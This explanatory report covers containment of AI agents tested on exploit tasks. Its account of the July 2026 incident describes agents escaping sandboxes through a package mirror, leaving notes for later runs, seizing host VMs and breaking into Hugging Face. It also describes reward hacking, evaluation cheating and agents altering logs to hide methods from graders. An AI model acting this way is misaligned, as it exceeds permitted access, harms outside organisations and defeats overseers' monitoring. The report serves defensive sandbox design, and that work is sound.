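# Network segmentation and defence in depth for testing AI agents that can exploit vulnerabilities

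## AI agents under test and the sandboxes that hold them

Network segmentation means dividing a computer network into zones and restricting which zones may contact which others. Defence in depth means using several controls against the same harm, so that no single failure is enough to cause it. Security engineers have long used both against human intruders. Now that AI developers test models that can attack software on their own, both are also used to keep each test inside the computers set aside for it. In 2026, agents being tested at several laboratories reached real systems outside their tests. In the most serious case, in July, agents under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

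### Agents, harnesses and a few terms from security

A language model by itself produces text. In *Agentic AI Security*, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) call most deployments of such models passive, because they answer prompts and do not pursue goals on their own. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a browser, to complete a task over many steps. The software that connects the model to its tools is called the harness. It gives the model its task and, as Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains, determines which actions the agent can take.

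The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the output as text, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a collection of hacking tasks, an average attempt took about 375 calls to the model and 70 minutes. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a sandbox is the restricted computer environment in which the run takes place.

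Five more terms come from ordinary computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets somebody do what the software should prevent, like a hotel room lock that opens if you lift the handle while turning it. An exploit is a worked-out method of using that flaw to break in, like the steps a thief follows to get through the door and reach the safe. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and that has no fix yet, as if the thief had found the fault in the lock before the lock company did. Privilege is what a user or program has permission to do, just as a hotel manager's card opens every room while a guest's opens only one. Egress is network traffic that leaves an environment, like the hotel's outgoing post.

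ExploitGym measures how well AI agents can turn a vulnerability into an exploit, which is the hard step. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a real vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The agent must use these to run code with privileges it should not have, and it proves success by retrieving a flag, a secret string it could not otherwise read. With two hours per task and the usual software defences turned off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120.

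### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Commercial models carry safeguards against this kind of work, chiefly classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Testing a model with its classifiers on mostly measures the classifiers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without OpenAI's default filters. With the filters back on, the agent was blocked before using any tools in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it got no further than exploring its environment. Anthropic found something similar with its model Fable 5, whose classifiers pass cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5's score therefore reveals almost nothing about the model behind the filter. It is close to the score of Opus 4.8 and far below that of Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model on cyber tasks at that point.

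Testers want to know about that model because filters can fail. Anthropic describes breaking its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it runs such tests to design safeguards, since it has to know the most a model can do before it can decide what protection a release needs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' models for much the same reason. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, to reproduce the conditions of a capable human attacker, the institute disables classifiers and had until then often granted internet access as well.

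Even with the filters off, models refuse some requests because of their training, but in ExploitGym the older GPT-5.4 declined only 36 of the 898 tasks on safety grounds. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the harness and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products could cut that tendency to less than a hundredth of its level under the sparse instructions typical of research tests. The configuration that measures a model's ability most accurately therefore also makes the agent more likely to attack systems outside its task, so testers have to rely more on the sandbox to contain it.

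Testers have not abandoned such tests despite the danger. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people and organisations in July, but its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation could resume under new controls.

### One run at OpenAI before July 2026

OpenAI has described its research environment as it stood before the incident. When an agent had to write an exploit for a flaw in a video-decoding library, for example, the environment started a container for the run. This was a walled-off set of files and processes with a command line, the Python programming language and perhaps a browser. It was meant to keep the agent's code away from the machine underneath and from other runs. In the published version of ExploitGym, the vulnerable program sits on a separate target,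 which the agent can attack, crash and reset as often as it needs.

The agent will soon need a tool that the container lacks, such as a debugger. On an ordinary computer, it would download one from a public package registry, a site that distributes software components. OpenAI did not want its containers to contact such sites directly, so it had them fetch packages from a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public packages. OpenAI hosted the mirror itself, using JFrog's Artifactory. The mirror reduced direct contact with the outside and made installation more reliable.

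For tasks that also needed web pages, OpenAI could add a controlled web cache called WebCache, which let a run read internet content under centrally enforced rules. Other tasks had neither internet access nor tools. OpenAI says these network controls were meant to address uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little insight into which model had done what on the network. It also managed the network boundary separately from the container, so in principle the boundary would stay in place if an agent took over the container.

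OpenAI describes this deliberate design as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. In hindsight, the weak point was the mirror. The containers had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach the mirror, which could reach the internet. In July, agents got out through the mirror by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities in Artifactory.

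The word "sandbox" may mislead a little, since it suggests a single barrier. The security engineer Ashley Kingscote argues in *Sandboxing and AI* (2026) that an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding assistant on a laptop, but that cyber evaluations need "an entire sandbox ecosystem" of isolation, network control and monitoring. Even a minimal setup has some opening. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* now prescribes no internet access by default, but it has to permit one outside connection, to the interface through which the agent reaches its model.

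### Why an agent probes its sandbox at all

The way models learn helps explain why an agent assigned to attack a video library might interact with the package mirror, even though its task gives it no obvious reason to. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. The grader usually checks only the result, not how the model achieved it. Reward hacking means earning the score in a way the task's designer did not intend.

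The tasks can be mundane. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular timestamp, though the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with full administrator privileges, and used them to change the timestamp. Another agent had to recreate a hidden software library by comparing outputs, but it found a flaw in the set-up that let it read the original, and copied it. In both cases the agent received a reward that reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove the July incident and found that the rate of out-of-bounds probing had risen as training went on.

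Other testers have seen milder forms of the same behaviour. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched past test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found that some agents had looked up published solutions on the web, and others had crashed a server with a flood of requests instead of exploiting the specific vulnerability the task called for. On one internal benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained false successes from crashing the server. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, so the task is partly at fault. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses the word without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. Every model in that analysis sometimes tried to cheat. The more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often, which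 AISI attributes to differences in training.

Tasks that cannot be solved make the problem worse. OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These are 22% of the collection but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the improvised message board through which separate runs traded notes. Wang and colleagues do not have a reference solution for every task and say only that some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, so some of the 198 may just be very hard. An agent cannot easily tell the difference during a run either, and an agent trained to persist keeps trying. Impossible tasks are not the only cause, since some agents in AISI's incident overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

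AI agents can attack real systems during a test without wanting to escape. Anthropic reviewed incidents in which its own models had attacked real organisations during tests, and concluded that the models never deviated from trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and that in some cases they tried to stop. AISI likewise concluded that its agents acted as they did in pursuit of the task. However, OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that the automated grader would not notice how they had got the answer. None of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors ultimately see. Even when an agent is only after a score, defenders who rely on such logs have to keep them out of its reach.

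Better training helps keep agents inside their sandboxes. Anthropic has built a test called Siren, with deliberately weakened sandboxes, some impossible tasks, and useful files and passwords left outside as bait. Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that Claude Mythos 5 took the bait in 25.8% of scenarios and the later Mythos 5.2 in 1.6%. Anthropic cautions that it made these sandboxes easy to leave, so the figures don't estimate real-world risk. The drop is still large, but a developer who runs thousands of attempts cannot treat 1.6% as zero, and an experimental model may not have had the later training.

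### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an opponent can do. For tests of this kind, the assumptions are that the agent may run any code inside the sandbox, may find flaws that nobody knew about, and may be one of many. They guide the sandbox's design and do not describe the typical run. In AISI's incident, where the agents had internet access by design, 112 of 122 runs involved no such action, but a sandbox is needed for the other ten. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

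The test has to let the agent run any code, because an agent without a command line could not show whether it can write an exploit. A restriction is therefore reliable only if the agent cannot remove it from inside the sandbox. Instructions in the task description and settings that the agent's own account can change do not meet this standard.

Good evidence supports the assumption about unknown flaws. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 retrieved the flag in 210 tasks but used the assigned vulnerability in only 120 of them. Wang and colleagues report that when agents took another route, they had usually come across a more powerful flaw close to the assigned one. More rarely, they judged the assigned flaw useless and looked for new ones. Some of these flaws may have been publicly known, since the benchmark uses old software versions, but the Artifactory vulnerabilities in July were not. Installing every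 available update is still necessary, but it cannot protect a service against a flaw that has no update.

Parts of this threat model are older than the agents. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) called for several different kinds of barrier, because any one might contain bugs and because even an air gap (no network connection) would not protect the monitors, the hardware or the integrity of the test.

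They wrote mainly about a single, very intelligent system, but laboratories now test many agents at once. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents were involved in the week of the OpenAI incident, each in its own sandbox. That many agents can share discoveries and combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions from different places. OpenAI now warns that defenders who assess each weakness separately may miss the resulting attack routes.

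## What it means for an agent to iterate on a vulnerability

An agent iterates when it uses what it learned from earlier attempts to build the next one. A barrier that has stopped an agent twenty times may still fail on the twenty-first attempt if the agent has learned from the first twenty how the barrier works.

CyberGym, a collection of over a thousand tasks on real software bugs, includes such a loop. As *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains, the agent receives a program's source code and a description of a bug, and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one. It sends a candidate to a server, which runs it against both versions. Unless the agent has declared the candidate final, the server returns a report on the crash, which the agent can use to improve its next candidate. Only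 the final candidate counts towards the score. An agent that sent a hundred random inputs and ignored the reports would not be iterating.

### Speed, skill and number of attempts

Iteration concerns how one attempt affects the next, whereas speed is the number of attempts per hour and skill is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. Let pₖ be the chance that attempt k succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. pₖ stays constant if an agent only repeats itself, and tends to rise if it iterates. The rise can be hard to see in test results because the tasks still unsolved after 200 attempts are mostly the hard ones.

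The ExploitGym results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the number of attempts alone explains little of an agent's success. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 286 and 289 model calls per task, but Opus 4.6 succeeded on only 15 tasks, about a tenth of Mythos Preview's total. GPT-5.4 made about 18% more calls than GPT-5.5 but solved fewer than half as many tasks. However, a call isn't quite the same as an attempt, and these totals can't separate the effect of better ideas from that of better use of feedback.

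Speed explains little about the attack on Hugging Face. The company recovered about 17,600 actions by the attacking agents between 9 and 13 July, according to its reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages fewer than three a minute, whereas an ordinary network scanner can send thousands of probes a second. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported from Hugging Face's account, but together they opened a way in. Hugging Face drew attention to how quickly agents can replace a path that has failed.

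### Where discoveries are kept

An agent needs some kind of memory to iterate, and agents under test have several kinds. The forms of iteration differ mainly in where the agent keeps what it has learned, which also determines how a defender can remove it.

| Form | Where the knowledge is kept | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Retries within a run | The agent's working memory and the files in its container | Ending the run and deleting the container |
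| Parallel runs | Separately in each run, unless the runs can communicate | Ending the runs |
| Discoveries carried from run to run | Shared services, outside accounts, leftover files and credentials | Wiping those places or separating the runs |
| Habits reinforced in training | The model itself | Further training, or withdrawing the model |

The most familiar form of iteration is retrying within a run. A cyber test has to allow this, because people who write exploits also work by trial and error. How much an agent can learn this way depends on how long the run lasts. Greenblatt found that many agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests ran for several days, compared with two hours in the published ExploitGym results.

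Running more parallel agents that share nothing is strictly repetition, but it still matters because these runs produce the discoveries that other forms of iteration preserve. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and a single lucky run is enough if its discovery persists after the run ends.

An agent's discoveries can outlast its run if they are stored where a later run can read them. Eric Wallace of OpenAI said at the Black Hat security conference that a model that has found a way through can leave it open for others, according to IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026). Greenblatt describes a case from 9 July in which one agent passed its notes to a newly started agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent read that the first had already inspected a certain piece of software, and decided not to inspect it again. Resetting a container didn't interrupt this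 kind of learning, because a reset returned the agent's own memory to an earlier state but didn't remove what the agent had written on a shared service.

Habits learned in training can carry over between runs without messages or files. If one training run in a thousand earns a high score with a shortcut, reinforcement learning makes that shortcut more likely in later runs. After OpenAI wiped its package mirror in early July, agents soon improvised a new message store there. Their model had been in training during the weeks when the earlier store existed and the internet could be reached through the mirror. OpenAI thinks that training probably made the idea more obvious to them, and wiping the mirror could not undo that.

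### Scanners, experts and open doors

A scanner that quickly checks a million addresses for one known flaw doesn't iterate, because the result at one address doesn't affect what it does at the next. Once the owners of those machines have patched the flaw, the scanner can't get in no matter how long it runs.

Fuzzers, which feed software malformed inputs until something crashes, are harder to classify. Common ones such as AFL++ keep the inputs that reached new parts of the program and vary them further, so they do iterate by the definition, within narrow limits. Unlike a fuzzer, an agent that gets nowhere with a video library may well turn to the package mirror instead. A defender therefore cannot limit the analysis to the program under test.

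A human expert who spends three weeks on a single flaw, keeping notes as she works, is iterating even if she makes very few attempts. Defences designed against patient intruders therefore remain useful against agents. But unlike the expert, an agent could be run as a thousand copies that all start from the same notes. OpenAI similarly warns organisations to stop assuming that an attacker's attention and ability to coordinate have human limits.

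An agent that gets access on its first attempt has not iterated. For example, OpenAI's agents needed no vulnerability to leave their first notes on the package mirror, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that allowed it. A defender can find this kind of gap by checking permissions before the test begins, but limiting retries would not stop an agent from using it. However, if the agent records where the gap is and later agents start from that record, the series of runs iterates even though the first run did not.

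### The arithmetic of many runs

Suppose that a sandbox has a gap that an agent finds in 0.1% of runs. The chance that a single run misses it is 0.999. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 1,000 runs in a batch miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is about 0.37. At least one run therefore finds the gap in about 63% of such batches. For a chance p per run and n runs, the general formula is:

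P(at least one run finds the gap) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance of finding the same gap is about 10% after 100 runs and 95% after 3,000. After 10,000 runs, finding it is practically certain.

A developer can also use the formula in reverse. To keep the chance of any find below 1% over 10,000 runs, the chance per run must be no more than about one in a million. Observation alone cannot establish a rate close to that low. After a thousand runs without a find, a developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only gaps that agents would find in more than about 0.3% of runs, which is some 3,000 times the required limit.

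The formula assumes that every run has the same chance and that no run affects another. Both assumptions fail in practice, and the resulting errors can be in opposite directions.

Runs of the same model share the same training and often the same instructions, so they tend to notice and overlook the same things. If only one model in ten can find the gap, and that model finds it in 1% of runs, the average over all models is still 0.1%. But if the developer picks one model at random and runs it 1,000 times, the chance of a find is about 10% instead of 63%. More runs of that model would barely change this chance, but switching to another model might. So if last year's model never found a gap, that is only weak evidence that this year's model won't.

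Communication between runs has the opposite effect. When runs are independent, one in a thousand finds a gap of this kind on average. If the first agent to find it tells the others, hundreds of runs may use it. Greenblatt reports that in July, the share of agents on the improvised message store that took part in the attack on Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them showed it could read data from the company's servers. Agents can also combine partial findings that would not be enough for an escape on their own, so they find even the first gap sooner than the formula predicts.

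A patch applied partway through an agent's attempts may reduce p to zero for one vulnerability but leave it unchanged for every other vulnerability in the same service, including those that nobody has found yet.

### Attempts and repairs at OpenAI, May to July 2026

The OpenAI incident shows the whole process over about ten weeks. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it had no permission to reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After searching for a solution for a long time, the agent tried to get the files through the package mirror. The attempt failed but accidentally left a file on the mirror. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a different file, deliberately left a request for it there. By the next day, other agents had found such notes, and more followed.

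On 8 May, one agent tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded with the same general approach, relying partly on additional information from the notes.

Next, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test crossed the boundary around the mirror's administration. They used a previously unknown flaw to take administrator control, and one of them created a lasting account. The agents kept this control until late on 4 July, when the volume of their activity made the mirror unavailable.

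OpenAI took the mirror offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July it brought a rebuilt mirror online, having blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send. New runs no longer received the shared credential. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's maker. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

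Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 35 hours after the failed attempts, agents reached the public internet again through the same mirror, using a separate flaw that was also previously unknown. The earliest runs in Greenblatt's data began at around 21:00 on 7 July, so agents may have needed only about three hours to find the new route. They may have taken longer, because the data cover only agents that later used the message store, and other runs may have started earlier.

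The repairs delayed the agents. Agents that tried to regain administrator control of the mirror on 9 July failed, and they succeeded only on 13 July, through another unknown flaw. By then, the boundary around the mirror's administration had held for a week and the boundary to the internet for two days.

On 9 July, two agents separately broke through a second boundary by taking control of the virtual machine that hosted their containers. One of them then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound firewall blocked the connection as designed, but it did not cover the other route out, through the mirror, which the agent used instead.

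On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had been exposed on the public web. From 11 to 13 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to break into the company's production systems. They went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

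On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier runs had left on the mirror. They used it to regain administrator control without having to repeat the earlier work. OpenAI blocked its research containers' access to the mirror on 20 July and later removed the mirror from that environment.

The early July repairs had fixed the flaws that the agents were known to have used, but left in place the mirror's own internet connection, which had made those flaws useful. Against an agent that iterates, patching such a service gains time, and how much depends on how many unknown flaws remain. Removing the connection closes every route through the service, including those nobody has found.

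OpenAI is the only source for most of the dates before 7 July. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not set out to confirm its report, and they saw one transcript from before the mirror was rebuilt, from the first agent believed to have gained administrator access. Such incidents may have continued after the July measures. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports on a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November 2026. The suit alleges that another agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. No court has yet tested the allegations.

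### Unsolved tasks, effort and training

OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and that over time they often turned to methods outside the task's limits. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message store, and an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of this difference may arise because agents stop once they solve a task, so those with unsolvable tasks have longer to find the store.

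More than 198 tasks may be impossible. Greenblatt cites an ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the assigned vulnerability. Both figures can be right. Agents sometimes retrieve the flag through a different flaw, and OpenAI's version of the test did not check which one they had used, so a task could be impossible as intended and still count as solved.

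OpenAI also varied its agents' budgets of reasoning tokens, the units of text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Some budgets were far larger than any in its products. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to take part in the message store. This does not prove that they were learning as they went, because an agent with a small, constant chance of noticing the store at each step would also be more likely to notice it in a longer run, by the same formula that applies to many runs. Either way, raising the budget to get a better measurement also places greater demands on the sandbox.

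The training figures bear most directly on learned habits. Out-of-bounds probing became more frequent during training, and was especially common when an expected tool or internet connection was missing or broken. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

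All of these figures are OpenAI's own. The training figures come from retrospective reviews, in which OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from past runs with newer methods and knowing what to look for. The direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its level, provided that OpenAI reviewed early and late parts of the training run in the same way. Even then, a model that had started to write more openly about its probing would seem to probe more. Greenblatt's investigation did not cover training, so it offers no independent check. A single training run that produced an unusually persistent model is also not a sound basis for estimating how other models behave.

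Still, the trend is what one would expect if training rewards agents for getting around obstacles. Repairing faulty tasks should help. OpenAI says it tries to do this, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended. Training can therefore reward an agent for using a gap that no human has noticed, so the training sandbox has to be as secure as the one used for testing.

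## Separating the agent's code from the machine it runs on

An agent's program can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or send a packet. It requests these operations through system calls. The kernel controls the disk, the network card and every other program's memory, so anyone who controls the kernel of the host, the machine the sandboxes run on, controls every sandbox. The boundaries between an agent and its host differ mainly in which kernel receives the agent's system calls and how much of the host's software those calls can reach.

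### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) provides a good standard for judging these boundaries. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. The study assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could run any program, which is close to the threat model for an agent under test. Physical barriers don't stop such a user, so the defence has to lie in whatever controls how programs run.

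Anderson's solution was the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. He set three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the checks can grant itself anything.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that runs without the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, and has to be as tamper-proof and as small as the rest of it.
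- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works in every case.

Anderson then applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with this memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself didn't qualify as the checker either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system had similar faults.

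In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles, two of which matter most here. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. Least privilege means that every program and every user should have only the privileges that the job requires. The OpenAI agent that changed a timestamp, for example, had a browser with administrator privileges, which it didn't need to post on a website.

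Least privilege mainly limits the damage from a failure. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of using agents into how likely a failure is and how much harm it could do. Anthropic reports that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible harm grows as agents become more capable and get more access.

### From process restrictions to virtual machines

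The table lists five boundaries, from weakest to strongest. The two strongest use virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own kernels. A program called a hypervisor divides the physical computer among them.

| Boundary | What the agent's code shares with the host | What has to fail | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions, such as seccomp and Landlock | The kernel, except for the calls and files that the rules block | The rules, or the kernel's handling of one permitted call | Little speed, but much work on the rules |
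| Container | The kernel | The kernel, the container software or a single setting | Little speed or memory |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A narrow part of the host's kernel | Normally the user-space kernel and then the host's | Slower system calls, and some programs won't run |
| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | The hypervisor, a few simulated devices and the processor | Any one of these | Memory and start-up time for an extra kernel |
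| Separate protected virtual machines, such as Airlock | The processor and its firmware | The processor, the firmware or the software that enforces the policy | Special hardware and slower bulk transfers |

Process restrictions limit what the agent's program can ask the host's kernel to do, but the program still runs directly on that kernel. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls and Landlock limits which files a program can use. A program cannot loosen these rules once they apply to it. The rules suit programs with predictable needs, such as a video player. An agent that writes exploits needs compilers, debuggers and other tools that are hard to predict, so rules strict enough to protect the kernel could easily make the test impossible.

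A container gives a group of programs its own view of the file system, the network and the other programs on the machine. It starts almost as quickly as an ordinary program, and most Linux software runs in it unchanged. However, the container shares its kernel with everything else on the host. This shared kernel fails Anderson's standard for the same reason as the Honeywell system. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, and even the fraction that any one machine runs is too much to analyse completely. A container can also fail without a kernel flaw if someone grants it a single excessive permission.

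*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., March 2026) tested leading models on SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks built on known container weaknesses. The models reliably escaped through common configuration mistakes and sometimes through harder flaws, but never through the hardest. Less than two months later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task.

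On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents escaped their containers and took over the surrounding virtual machine. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose guidance Marchand and colleagues cite, treats separation by a hypervisor as the bare minimum. It also recommends using a container inside the virtual machine to remove privileges the job does not need. Much open-source agent software still relies on ordinary containers because they are fast and compatible.

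A user-space kernel adds a second kernel between the agent and the host. Google's gVisor runs as an ordinary program, handles most of the agent's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An agent that finds a flaw in gVisor still has to get past the host's kernel using those calls. This brings the interface with the host closer to something people could analyse, though gVisor is a substantial program with flaws of its own. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points to published vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code.

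gVisor's extra handling slows down programs that make many system calls, and software that depends on unusual kernel features may not work. gVisor is also unsuitable as the target in a test of Linux kernel flaws, because the agent would be attacking a different kernel.

In a virtual machine, the agent can have a real Linux kernel to itself. If it takes over that kernel, it controls only the virtual machine and still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor to reach the host. As early as 1972, Anderson recommended studying a control program that would give each user a virtual machine. He also suggested putting functions on physically separate machines. Amazon's Firecracker provides only a few simulated devices, which leaves less code for an agent to attack and reduces the time and memory each virtual machine needs.

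A full-featured virtual machine offers much more to attack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent skilled at exploiting vulnerabilities. Even a display added code that an agent could exploit. This is a good reason to remove every device the test does not need, but a weaker reason to reject small virtual machines, which have no display.

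OpenAI now uses virtual machines to separate agents from the underlying computer, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company had its own agents attack its defences, the findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines.

### How Airlock separates the agent from its supervisor

Many sandboxes have a supervisor, a program that decides which files and network addresses the agent may use and logs what the agent does. If the supervisor runs on the same kernel as the agent, an agent that takes over that kernel can switch off the checks or rewrite the log. Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines.

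Both are confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor prevents the host from reading or altering. Cloud customers usually use such machines to protect their data from the cloud provider, but a sandbox has to protect the host from the virtual machine. Airlock uses the same hardware to protect the supervisor from the agent, and also from the host in case the agent takes over the host. One drawback is that monitoring software on the host can no longer inspect the agent's memory.

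The agent's virtual machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. It has one simulated device for sending messages and another for files, and the supervisor's virtual machine operates both. Firmware below the two operating systems lets the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's. Once this rule is in force, neither the agent nor the host can change it.

Suppose the agent wants to fetch a web page:

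1. A small program next to the agent, called the broker, intercepts the request and passes it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the network policy.
3. If the policy permits the request, the supervisor opens the connection from its own virtual machine and relays the data.
4. If the site requires a key, the supervisor inserts the real one. The agent only ever holds a fake.

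An agent that takes over the broker, or even its own kernel, can send the supervisor any request, but the supervisor still checks each one. The supervisor also opens the connections between the two machines itself and refuses any that the agent's side tries to open.

The supervisor's virtual machine also stores the agent's files. When the agent's machine requests a file, a policy engine inside the program that serves the files allows or denies the request. The policy engine can restrict every program in the agent's machine, including the broker. After a takeover, however, the agent's kernel can misreport which program made the request. Only restrictions on the whole machine are then certain to hold, so a developer should not store a sensitive file where even one program in that machine is allowed to read it.

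Airlock copies its log to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new encrypted (HTTPS) connection waits until the service has stored its entry. File accesses don't wait, and Airlock sends their entries in batches every two seconds. If the agent later took over the supervisor's machine as well, it could erase only the last few seconds of entries for file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. Anything logged after the takeover would be unreliable.

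Airlock comes closer to Anderson's requirements than a supervisor on a shared kernel does. Neither the agent nor the host can alter the checks without breaking the hardware protection or the supervisor's software. The two devices are also the only intended way for data to leave the agent's machine.

The policy engine mediates file access less completely. It checks a program's rights when the program opens a file and reuses the result while the file stays open, a kind of shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The agent's kernel can also cache data it has read, so later reads may never reach the supervisor's machine. These shortcuts matter little if the policy doesn't change during a run. A developer who tightens the policy partway through should end the run and start a new one.

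The amount of code is also still a problem. The file policy engine adds only 552 lines, which a few people could check thoroughly, but the supervisor's machine runs a complete Linux kernel, and Airlock's protection depends on the agent not taking over that kernel. The agent can attack it only through the two devices. This is a large improvement over a shared kernel, but nobody can analyse all of the code behind those devices.

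### Airlock's assumptions, exclusions and costs

Airlock assumes that the protection in Arm's processors and firmware works as specified, that the supervisor's software handles hostile requests correctly, and that the user has chosen the right policy. A verifier can remotely check which software the supervisor's machine started with, but not whether an attacker has since taken it over.

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of remote services that the policy permits. They reduce side channels, which leak information through means such as timing or shared hardware, but don't claim to eliminate them. For example, an agent working with a compromised host could still signal to it through the timing of certain requests.

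If the agent takes over the host, Airlock would still keep the real keys away from the agent, but could not stop it from using the host's other network connections. The host therefore needs its own network restrictions.

Airlock is also a prototype. Nobody could yet buy a processor with the Arm protection it needs, so its designers measured its speed on a Radxa development board that imitates the protection in software. They used an emulator to check that the system worked. They argue for its security by analysing the design, and their experiments do not include an agent trying to break out.

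Bulk data transfer slowed the most. Socket throughput, the rate at which the agent's programs could exchange data with the supervisor, was 51–70% lower than between two programs in the same virtual machine. Very short messages were slightly faster, but a round trip with 256 kilobytes took more than twice as long. Most file operations lost no more than 14% of their speed, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately took about 2.5 times as long.

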